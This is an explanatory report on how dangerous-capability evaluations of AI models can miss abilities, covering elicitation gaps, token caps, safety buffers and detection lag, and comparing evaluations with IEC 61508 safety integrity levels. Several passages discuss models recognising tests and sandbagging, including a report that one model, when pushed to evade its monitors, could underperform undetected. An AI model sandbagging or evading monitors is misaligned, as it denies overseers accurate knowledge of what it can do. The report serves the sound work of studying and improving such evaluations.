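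Elicitation sometimes fails by accident because evaluators use a poor prompt or a clumsy tool, and more work usually reduces these failures. A sandbagging model underperforms because it is being tested, so extra attempts may all fail for the same reason. The models best able to recognise a test and respond strategically are also likely to be the most capable. If they sandbag, evaluators will miss capabilities most often in the models where detection matters most.

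Sandbagging can therefore set a minimum false-negative rate that better ordinary elicitation cannot reduce. Suppose that 10% of models above a threshold would sandbag and that evaluators miss half of those. Even if the evaluators missed none of the others, they would still miss 5% of all models above the threshold, more than the 3.6% allowed in the earlier example.

To sandbag only on tests, a model has to recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the model, it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, these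 figures show how well the models can recognise tests when prompted, not how often they think about it unprompted.

Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found such mentions in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. According to the news site Transformer, Astra mentioned testing much more often than its predecessor, even though it puts less of its thinking into words, so the true rate of awareness may be higher. In robot-control tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and none appeared in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2. Summaries can leave out parts of the full reasoning, so their absence is only weak evidence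 that Fable was unaware.

A model that recognises a test may still do its best, and the evidence on how awareness changes behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more often than earlier models but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. But one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

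Most of this research tests whether models behave better when they suspect a test, not whether they hide what they can do, and none of these figures is a rate of sandbagging on capability tests. Jang and colleagues came closer by examining whether frontier models would reason about holding back during training. Some did when they had enough information about how the training worked, and more often when they discovered it for themselves. The researchers concluded that models' willingness to act on a plan, rather than their ability to devise one, is currently the main limit on such behaviour. That is reassuring about current models, but the next round of training could change that willingness. When OpenAI updated the alignment section of Astra's system card, it cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

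### What a stronger calibration study would need

A better study would need many more models and, above all, many more ways of hiding an ability. *AuditBench* (2026) is a step in this direction, though it covers behaviours rather than capabilities. It tests auditing methods on models with a range of planted behaviours and several kinds of training, and the models must not simply confess when asked. A study of capabilities should include large, recent models and long, open-ended tasks, and should give evaluators only the examples they would have in a real assessment.

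Several teams should work blind, with methods and time limits fixed in advance, so that the results reflect the procedure a company would use before a release. They should also examine models that are not sandbagging, so that the study measures false positives too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows how to report this. It set its detection threshold to wrongly flag 10% of 171 genuine models. At that threshold, it caught 28 of 31 sandbagging runs in which the underperformance was targeted but only 11 of 31 in which it was uniform, a weakness that an overall average would have hidden.

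The scoring should reward honest probabilities. To win the auditing game, the blue team had to assign a probability of underperforming of at least 90% to each underperforming model and at most 50% to each harmless one, and Taylor and colleagues think this probably led the team to exaggerate. A rule that penalised confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones would show whether a team that says "5%" is wrong about one time in twenty. Companies need to know this to turn their evaluators' judgements into an error probability.

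Frontier companies could afford the evaluators' time. In the final auditing game, the blue team had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, examining 82 models with a hidden ability and 82 without would take about 7,900 hours, or roughly four years of work for one person. Examining larger models on longer tasks would cost more. It would be harder to find enough genuinely different ways for an ability to stay hidden, and to know that they resemble the ways real models might hide one.

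## How much capability turns up after the first evaluation?

Evaluators can also measure what they missed by retesting an ordinary model with more computation, better tools or further training, then subtracting its first score from the new one. The difference is an elicitation gap only if both tests start from the same model and use the same tasks. It is a minimum estimate of the gap, because the second test may also fall short of the model's full ability.

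### More computation for the same model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. Until late 2025 these caps had little effect on the results of hacking tests, because most models got stuck before reaching them. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular had given models much higher limits than usual on their private hacking tasks, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

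Each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If a company had set its threshold at 20%, evaluators who stopped at 2 million tokens would have cleared the model, even though it was well above the threshold with 50 million.

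McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. Each model could summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. It made ten attempts at each task, and in only five of them did it learn whether each answer was right.

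| Benchmark | Usual cap, in tokens | Raised cap | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

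These are true elicitation gaps, though some of the estimates are rough. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied so much between models that the spread was about as large as the average gain.

On the two software benchmarks, the size of the gap depends heavily on the first evaluators' token cap. The usual caps were already high, so raising them added almost nothing. But AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A company therefore can't look up a single elicitation gap for software engineering and apply it to its own test.

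On Humanity's Last Exam, models also gained more when they were told whether their answers were right (15.5 points) than when they weren't (8.3 points). McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as whether a program runs or an exploit works. They counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. This rule is appropriate only for an attacker who can recognise a right answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

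### Why a cap hides the hardest tasks

A token cap understates a model's ability most on the hardest tasks, where capability thresholds usually are. In hacking and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's test The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

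Researchers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. AISI had estimated time horizons for hacking with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and acknowledged that this understated what frontier models could do. Raising the cap to 50 million increased the estimated frontier horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. If a company's threshold were an eight-hour task, raising the cap would move the same model from far below the threshold to far above it.

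The gap is also growing. AISI found that the trend in horizons over the previous year was about 60% steeper on the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. In a study of two simulated attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical ability from the person running the model.

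More tokens do not always help. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks at 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All kept improving, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens improved results less, and starting a fresh session became more efficient than extending the old one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ten leading models plateaued in longer runs. Running several attempts in parallel helped less than it could have, because the models had trouble choosing the right answer from their own attempts.

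*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a budget matters without new runs, by rescoring completed runs as if they had stopped earlier. This avoids the chance differences that arise when comparing separate runs. On a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending, though unevenly. On a test of defensive work, runs that cost more did not necessarily do better.

Evaluators can use such curves to decide when to stop. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower limit. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how large the full gap was. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that more of the same effort would not help. HealthBench scores levelled off early for every model, and McFadyen and colleagues could not say whether the models lacked the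 knowledge or the set-up did not bring it out.

### Differences that are not elicitation gaps

Some large and widely quoted differences come from changing the model rather than the elicitation. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated how many errors a perfect selector would avoid by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. It would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark. If every model also had ten tries at every question, and a perfect judge picked out any correct answer at no cost, the reduction would be 82%.

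That second figure assumes 210 answers to each question, at about 55 times the cost of asking the best model once, and a judge who already knows the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, this method scored 100%, but 210 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option. Fowler and colleagues therefore give an upper limit for a pool of models, which is relevant to an attacker who can use several at once. Their result doesn't show how far an evaluation underestimated any single model.

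*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test weak or outdated models and then draw conclusions about "AI". It identified 18,574 papers evaluating language models and placed the models on a common scale of capability. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available when the researchers tested it, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place and used a model with a score on the scale, the median gap was only 3.5 points. These gaps reflect the researchers' choice of model, not a failure to bring out a model's abilities.

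The audit found that, among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor can't tell from this whether the researchers used a poor setting. But without a record of the setting, nobody can later repeat the first test and measure what it missed.

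Gains from a new version of a model can also be mistaken for gains from better elicitation. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The older version's score may have been accurate. In other cases, only the interpretation of the results changes. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical and biological weapons, but decided after further analysis that it had not, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

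AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* shows how evaluators can distinguish these cases. Before trying a new method, researchers establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a pilot. They guard against data leakage, in which test answers end up in the material used to improve the model's performance. They also report methods that failed, in the same format as those that worked, because readers who saw only the largest gains would overestimate how much elicitation usually adds.

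### Setting a safety buffer from past gaps

A company with a record of past gaps can use them to set its safety buffer. In the invented Larch example, the developer set the biological threshold at 60 correct answers out of 100. Suppose it had tested ten earlier models before release and again a year later with much better methods, and their scores had risen by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15 and 27 points.

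The average gap is about 8 points. If the developer used that as its buffer, it would act on any score of 52 or more. But a model exactly at the threshold with a gap of 11 would score 49 in its first evaluation and pass. The gaps of 15 and 27 would cause the same mistake, so this buffer would fail for three models in ten.

A buffer of 15 points covers nine of the ten gaps and lowers the trigger to 45. A model at the threshold with a gap of 27 would score 33 and pass. On the developer's own record, the buffer therefore has a false-negative rate of one in ten for models at the threshold. Models further above the threshold are easier to catch. With the same gap, a model whose true score was 75 would score 48 and set off the trigger. Larch passes with a score of 42. If its gap is like those of most earlier models, it is below the threshold, but if its gap is 27, its true score is 69.

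The next model may be riskier than this record suggests. If its gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking with the previous ten, it has a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of exceeding the second largest of them. A buffer of 27 points, enough for every past case, would still have a 1 in 11 chance of being too small. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need 99 past gaps and a buffer as large as the biggest, and to reduce it to 0.1%, it would need 999 past gaps.

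Larger buffers also cause more false positives. With a trigger at 33, the developer would have to treat Larch as dangerous, along with any harmless model that scored 33 or more. A company that wants both few misses and few false positives has to shrink the gaps by putting more work into the first evaluation.

Past gaps between the first and second rounds of testing are an uncertain guide to future ones. The second round probably missed something too, so the true gaps were larger than the recorded ones. Newer models gain more from extra computation, so their gaps may be larger than past ones. But if a company has since raised its token caps, it has removed one cause of its old gaps, and a buffer based on them would be too wide. The company then has few comparable cases to work from.

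A buffer measured in compute instead of points has the same problem. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Over most of that range, elicitation alone would have used up the sixfold buffer that Anthropic abandoned.

### When elicitation puts a ceiling on risk

A claim that a model is below a capability threshold needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when elicitation can provide one. Evaluators replace the person or system in the threat scenario with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in tries hard and fails, the original should fail too.

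When the danger comes from people, the comparison is between the evaluators' labour and skill and the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger than the pool of lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each member is probably more skilled. The team also needs any data and access the attackers would have. For example, if attackers could train the model further, evaluators must be able to as well.

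The comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Once a company has published a model's weights, outside researchers can keep improving the tools and training methods for years, and Redwood Research doubts that any one team could match their combined work. If the model stays on secure servers, the company can repeat its tests as methods improve and add safeguards when the results change.

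Evaluators can have more money than an attacker and still spend less on the task that matters. In AISI's hacking tests, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several runs of each, whereas a criminal with a single target can spend their whole budget on it.

The model may instead be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can try to train this behavior away, but Redwood Research explains that this works only under certain conditions. One is that the model underperforms on the training tasks too, since otherwise training has nothing to correct. This is why training Oak on other tasks in the auditing games barely changed its hacking score.

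The training must also penalise underperformance, so someone has to recognise the model's best work or demonstrate work that is as good. Human examples may not be enough. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, and Redwood Research warns that copying human methods could make such agents worse. Finally, the training has to remove the behaviour, which may take more examples than evaluators can obtain. Redwood Research thought the models of the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way. OpenAI has since found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could sandbag without being detected.

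A frontier company can match the people in the threat scenario most easily in automated AI research, because it can use its own staff. Google notes that most of its threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors, and few actors have more resources than Google. Its researchers have the data, the computing power, full access to the model and a commercial reason to get as much from it as they can. If they can't get a model to do their work after months of trying, a rival or a thief probably can't either.

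That argument is weakest when a company needs it to decide whether to release a new model, because staff have hardly used the model by then. It also depends on staff noticing how much the model contributes, which METR doubted about Anthropic's survey. And it would fail if the model were deliberately holding back on research.

The argument also doesn't apply to biological weapons. Google's evaluators can easily exceed the low to medium resources of the attackers in its scenario, but they can't carry the plan through to a working weapon. They rely instead on questions, expert red-teaming and laboratory trials of related tasks, and Google concedes that model evaluations are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

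### How far detection lags behind capability

Even a company that tests every model may discover a dangerous capability some time after it first appears. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It assumes that danger can be measured on a single scale and that each test checks for a certain level of it. The tests never detect a level above an AI system's true level, but they are imperfect and may miss levels below it. Evaluators use the highest level detected as their estimate.

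The quality of testing at each level *u* is a rate *r*(*u*), which is higher where tests are more numerous or more sensitive. If the threshold is at *y*\* and the system has reached a higher level *y*, the chance that no test has yet detected the crossing is:

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level can show that the system exceeds the threshold. If the rate of such tests is a constant 0.5 per unit, a system one unit above the threshold has a 61% chance of going undetected. At a rate of 2 per unit, the chance is 14%.

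In the main example in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and each step of AI progress adds 1. With thorough testing at every level, evaluators detect the crossing after half a step on average. With a quarter of the detection rate, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and there is a chance of just under 10% that they never detect it at all. (Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.)

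Detection becomes much less reliable if the tests thin out soon after the threshold. Suppose the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The chance of never detecting the crossing is then about 10% with thorough testing below that level and 40% with sparse testing. If the threshold is above level 6, the chance is over 80% in both cases.

The average delay can be misleading because it includes only crossings that evaluators eventually detect. In the sparse case, removing the harder tests lowers the average from 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though evaluators then miss far more crossings.

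If evaluators concentrate on tests for extreme danger, with thin testing up to level 6 and thorough testing above it, the delay grows by about one step and they get little warning as systems approach the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They expect competition to discourage companies from building the harder tests, because these take time and a delayed release is costly.

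A token cap can have the same effect as missing tests. A company may have a hard test that takes an expert 20 hours, but if the company stops every run at 2.5 million tokens, the test will almost never detect anything. Raising the cap can restore coverage at the top of the scale without any new tasks.

The figures depend on invented detection rates, and real dangers don't fall neatly on one scale. The formula also assumes that tests are independent, so it would overstate the chance of detecting a model that sandbags. The delay is measured in steps of AI progress, not months. If a company released a new model at every step and tested as sparsely as in the example, it would typically release one or two models above the threshold before testing detected one.

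## What do safety integrity levels require, and do they fit AI evaluations?

None of the companies discussed so far has said how often its evaluations can be allowed to miss a dangerous model. Engineers who protect people from chemical plants, trains and machinery have had to set similar limits for decades. Many use IEC 61508, an international standard that sorts protective systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely they must fail. SIL 4 is the strictest.

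### From a hazard to a level

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard IEC 61508 in the late 1990s and revised it in 2010. It covers electrical and computer-based systems that keep people safe, such as railway signals and emergency shutdown systems. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker has to lift to clean the blade.

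Engineers start with the hazard and work out what has to happen to prevent the injury. Here, the protective function is that whenever someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor cuts out and a brake stops the blade within one second. Engineers then assess the risk to determine how reliable this function has to be. It has to be more reliable if the blade could take off a hand than if it would only leave a bruise, and more reliable if workers lift the cover many times a day than if they lift it once a month. In the guide, the result is SIL 2, which applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake.

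The standard measures a function's reliability in one of two ways, depending on how often the function has to act. If that is no more than once a year, the measure is the probability that the function fails when it has to act, called the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If it is more often, or all the time, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
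|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |

Each band includes its lower bound but not its upper one. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, and the testing company Intertek (2026) give these figures. The fifth part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), sets the bottom of the SIL 4 bands as the limit for any single system, with a possible exception for very simple ones.

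For a function that rarely has to act, engineers can calculate the level from a short formula, which appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a reprint of IEC's answers to common questions:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

Suppose a pressure vessel's ordinary controls fail about once in 20 years, and the vessel will then burst unless a shutdown system acts. The owner will accept one death from this cause per 100,000 years. If a worker always stands beside the vessel and could not escape, the shutdown system may fail on at most 0.00001/0.05 of demands, or 1 in 5,000, which is SIL 3. If the worker is there only a tenth of the time, the limit is 1 in 500, or SIL 2. If the worker would also escape nine times out of ten, the limit is 1 in 50, or SIL 1. If the burst in that last case would kill ten people, and the owner will accept such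 an accident only a tenth as often, the limit returns to 1 in 500, or SIL 2.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a rougher alternative: engineers sort likelihood, consequence, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm into broad categories, then choose a level from the combination. With either method, somebody first has to decide how much risk is tolerable. IEC does not decide this or prescribe a level for any particular function.

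### Why a level also prescribes methods

Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a valve will stick or a relay will burn out. Design faults are different, because every copy of the design has the same fault and will fail in the same circumstances. Carrone's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up 39 seconds into the flight sequence on its first launch, in 1996. Software reused from Ariane 4 could not convert a number that was too large, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer had identical hardware and software and had already shut down for the same reason, so a third copy would not have helped.

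IEC accepts that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore assigns each level working methods as well as a target failure rate. According to Ron Bell, a former chair of the IEC working group on functional safety, the standard's tables rate techniques at each level from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". These techniques include formal methods, in which engineers use mathematics to specify and check a program. Carrone explains that even SIL 1 requires documented and repeatable development, thorough checking and independent assessment.

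Under the standard, developers who meet all the requirements for a level can claim to have achieved its target failure rate. A SIL 3 label on software may therefore mean only that the developers used methods that experienced engineers consider good enough for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, without anyone having measured that rate.

### How much testing a target takes

A target failure rate and the confidence that a system meets it are separate numbers. SIL 2 requires a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 1%. A developer can claim this with 50% statistical confidence if the system passes 69 independent tests without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure, and 99% takes 459. A requirement of "SIL 2" therefore doesn't specify how much test evidence is needed unless it also states a confidence level.

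| Level | PFD must be below | Tests without failure for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For systems that work continuously, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the requirement for SIL 4 at 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours without failure, or about 34,000 years.

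Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this problem. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered life-critical software that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority's output. The calculated reliability is very high only if the versions are assumed to fail independently, and checking that assumption would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

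Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the same problem through Bayes' theorem. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has just run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or experience with similar products, could help somewhat, but nowhere near enough to make up for the shortage of testing.

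Aviation nevertheless uses targets in this range. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), they run from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion for the most critical. As with the higher SILs, manufacturers must support the strictest targets largely with evidence about design and development. The British nuclear limits mentioned earlier apply to deaths rather than equipment failures. The upper limit, 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, is about one in 90 million per hour, and the level regulators consider broadly acceptable is a hundred times lower.

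### An evaluation as a protective function

We can treat a dangerous-capability evaluation as a protective function. A demand occurs when a company evaluates a model that is above a capability threshold. The evaluation fails if it doesn't find the model above the threshold, so its false-negative rate is its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

In the earlier example with a 20% prior, a 1% error probability requires a false-negative rate of 3.6%, which is in the SIL 1 band, and a 0.1% error probability requires 0.36%, which is in the SIL 2 band. As calculated earlier, showing the first rate at 95% confidence would take detecting the capability in every one of about 82 planted models, and showing the second would take about 830. Showing that the rate is at least within the SIL 1 band would take 29 planted models, again with no misses.

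The example's actual test missed 30% of dangerous models, which is too many for any SIL. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions* notes that functions that reduce a risk by a factor of ten or less are usually called "sub-SIL". In the blind auditing games, the evaluators missed two of the four underperforming models. None of the published elicitation studies described here would support a SIL 1 claim for the kind of evaluation that companies run before a release.

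The prior plays much the same role as the demand rate in a plant. If experts thought a model had a 50% chance of being above the threshold, a 1% error probability would require a false-negative rate of 0.9%, which falls within SIL 2. A company that expects its next model to be much stronger should therefore use a better evaluation, just as a plant whose controls often fail needs a better shutdown system.

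The level also has to cover the people who act on the result. When an operator has to respond to an alarm, HSE counts the operator as part of the protective system. It typically assumes that operators fail to respond correctly on 10% of demands, and that exceptional care might reduce this to 1%. At an AI company, a committee usually decides what a test score means. If the tests flagged 96.4% of dangerous models and the committee acted on nine flags in ten, the whole procedure would miss 13% of dangerous models and no longer meet SIL 1. A committee with several weeks to deliberate may do better than an operator with a few minutes, but it also has to consider what a positive finding would cost the company.

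Engineers have long traded missed dangers against false alarms. Bell lists designs for SIL 2 shutdown systems from a draft of the standard. With two channels, either of which can shut down the plant, a false shutdown occurs about once a year. If both channels must agree, it occurs about once every 1,281 years, but a single failed channel can then prevent a necessary shutdown. Designs with three channels, two of which must agree, cause a false shutdown every 20 to 168 years. A company with three evaluations for the same threshold could use the same two-of-three rule, as long as the evaluations tended to miss different models.

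### Demands that nobody can count

Engineers can tell from a plant's records when the pressure rose too high and whether the shutdown system worked. An AI company can't keep such records for its evaluations, because it doesn't know which of its models were above the capability threshold. If an evaluation misses one, the company records the model as harmless, and it can discover the mistake only if someone later elicits more capability from the model or misuses it. Evaluators therefore have to rely on planted cases for evidence that industrial engineers can partly get from normal operation.

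The level an evaluation meets also depends on whether we count demands across one company or the whole industry. One company may rarely have a model cross a given threshold, but suppose the whole industry evaluates 20 models a year that are above some threshold. With a false-negative rate of 3.6%, evaluations would miss about 0.7 of them each year, and with 0.36%, about one every 14 years. Because these demands occur more than once a year, the standard's hourly column would apply. The first rate comes to about 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> failures per hour, which is too high for any level, and the second comes to 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is only SIL 1. Each evaluation is one level worse than it would be for a company that rarely has such a model.

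A failure can also last much longer. When a shutdown system fails, the emergency is usually over within hours. A model that wrongly passes an evaluation stays in use until somebody notices the mistake, and users may make millions of attempts with it in the meantime. If the company has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model.

### Failures that go together

The formula for the hazard rate holds only if the protective system fails independently of whatever creates the demand. Omron's reprint warns that a common cause, such as a shared power supply, can disable a plant's controls and its shutdown system together, so the shutdown system is unavailable when it is needed.

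An AI evaluation may be more likely to miss the most dangerous models, because they are probably also the best able to sandbag. An average false-negative rate would hide this. If evaluators missed 1% of models slightly above the threshold and 30% of those far above it, the average might still be low if most of the planted models were only slightly above it.

Evaluations can also have design faults like Ariane's. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical inability argument. Testers identify ways the model could cause a catastrophe, design simpler tasks it would have to be able to do first, and show that it fails them even after fine-tuning. The argument also assumes that the testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues consider this assumption hard to justify, because testers will probably not find the best software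 tools to combine with the model. If the assumption is false, it is likely to be false for every model the testers examine, and repeating the test will not reveal the problem. Companies that use the same public benchmarks or hire the same outside testers may all miss the same capability.

Planted cases do not fully solve this. If the 82 models hid their abilities in only ten ways, they might provide no more evidence than about a dozen independent cases.

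### Models that change, and models that react

A shutdown system can break without anyone noticing, because it is idle most of the time. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that hidden failures may prevent it from working when needed. Engineers therefore test it at regular intervals. If a hidden failure occurs about once in 50 years and engineers test the system every year, it will be out of action about 1% of the time. If they test it only every ten years, it will be out of action about 9% of the time, which moves the same equipment from the edge of SIL 2 almost to the bottom of SIL 1.

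AI evaluations become less reliable over time, even though they have no parts to wear out. Test questions leak into training data, attackers get better tools, and each generation of models may hide its abilities in new ways. Engineers can use records of other valves to estimate how fast a valve deteriorates, but nobody has comparable records for evaluations. A company would have to repeat the planted-model study for each new generation, because last year's 82 successes might no longer apply.

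The hardest difference to allow for is that a model may sandbag when tested, whereas the pressure in a boiler does not depend on whether an inspector is present. In the earlier example, sandbagging alone kept the false-negative rate from falling below 5%. Such an evaluation could not exceed SIL 1, however good it was at finding ordinary hidden abilities.

IEC 61508 is little help with sandbagging. The IEC guide states that the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people damaging or interfering with a protective system. Sandbagging is more like that interference than like a fault, except that it comes from the model being tested.

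AI can also be part of the evaluation, since companies often use one model to grade another. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because it can make a system harder to understand, predict and verify. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* says this refers to AI that corrects faults in a control system, and suggests giving AI components a share of the allowance for random failures instead. But the concern also applies to automated graders, so on a strict reading, an evaluation that depended on one could not qualify for SIL 2.

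### What engineers dislike about SILs

Engineers have criticised SILs for as long as they have used them. The most damaging objection is that developers who carefully follow the methods required at each level may still miss the target failure rate, and could not prove it if they met it. Carrone describes these methods as the result of value judgements. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York acknowledge "long-standing reservations about SILs" and cite John McDermid's 2001 paper "Software safety: where's the evidence?"

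Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that the standard has designers assess hazards one at a time. His example is an experimental jet fuel that was less likely to burn fiercely in a crash but might have made engine failures more likely. Under the standard, designers could eliminate the fire hazard and then reduce the risk of engine failure to its own tolerable level, without checking whether the total risk had gone up. AI companies also judge each threshold separately. If a company makes ten independent below-threshold claims about a model, each with a 1% error probability, the chance that at least one is wrong is almost 10%.

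Ladkin also reports a criticism by the software engineer Martyn Thomas that the standard gives developers no guidance on functions that are allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. Such functions fall outside the table, although they may be critical and hard to build. Today's AI evaluations would probably fall outside it too. If companies adopted SILs unchanged, an evaluation that missed 15% of dangerous models and one that missed 60% would both be "sub-SIL", although the difference is important.

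### Are AI companies' levels like SILs?

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt safety engineering's methods as well as its term "safety case". They think developers concentrate too much on showing, at the end of development, that a model doesn't do bad things. Aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They propose that developers keep a log of hazards, document the risk that remains after each safeguard, and maintain the safety case from early design until the system is retired.

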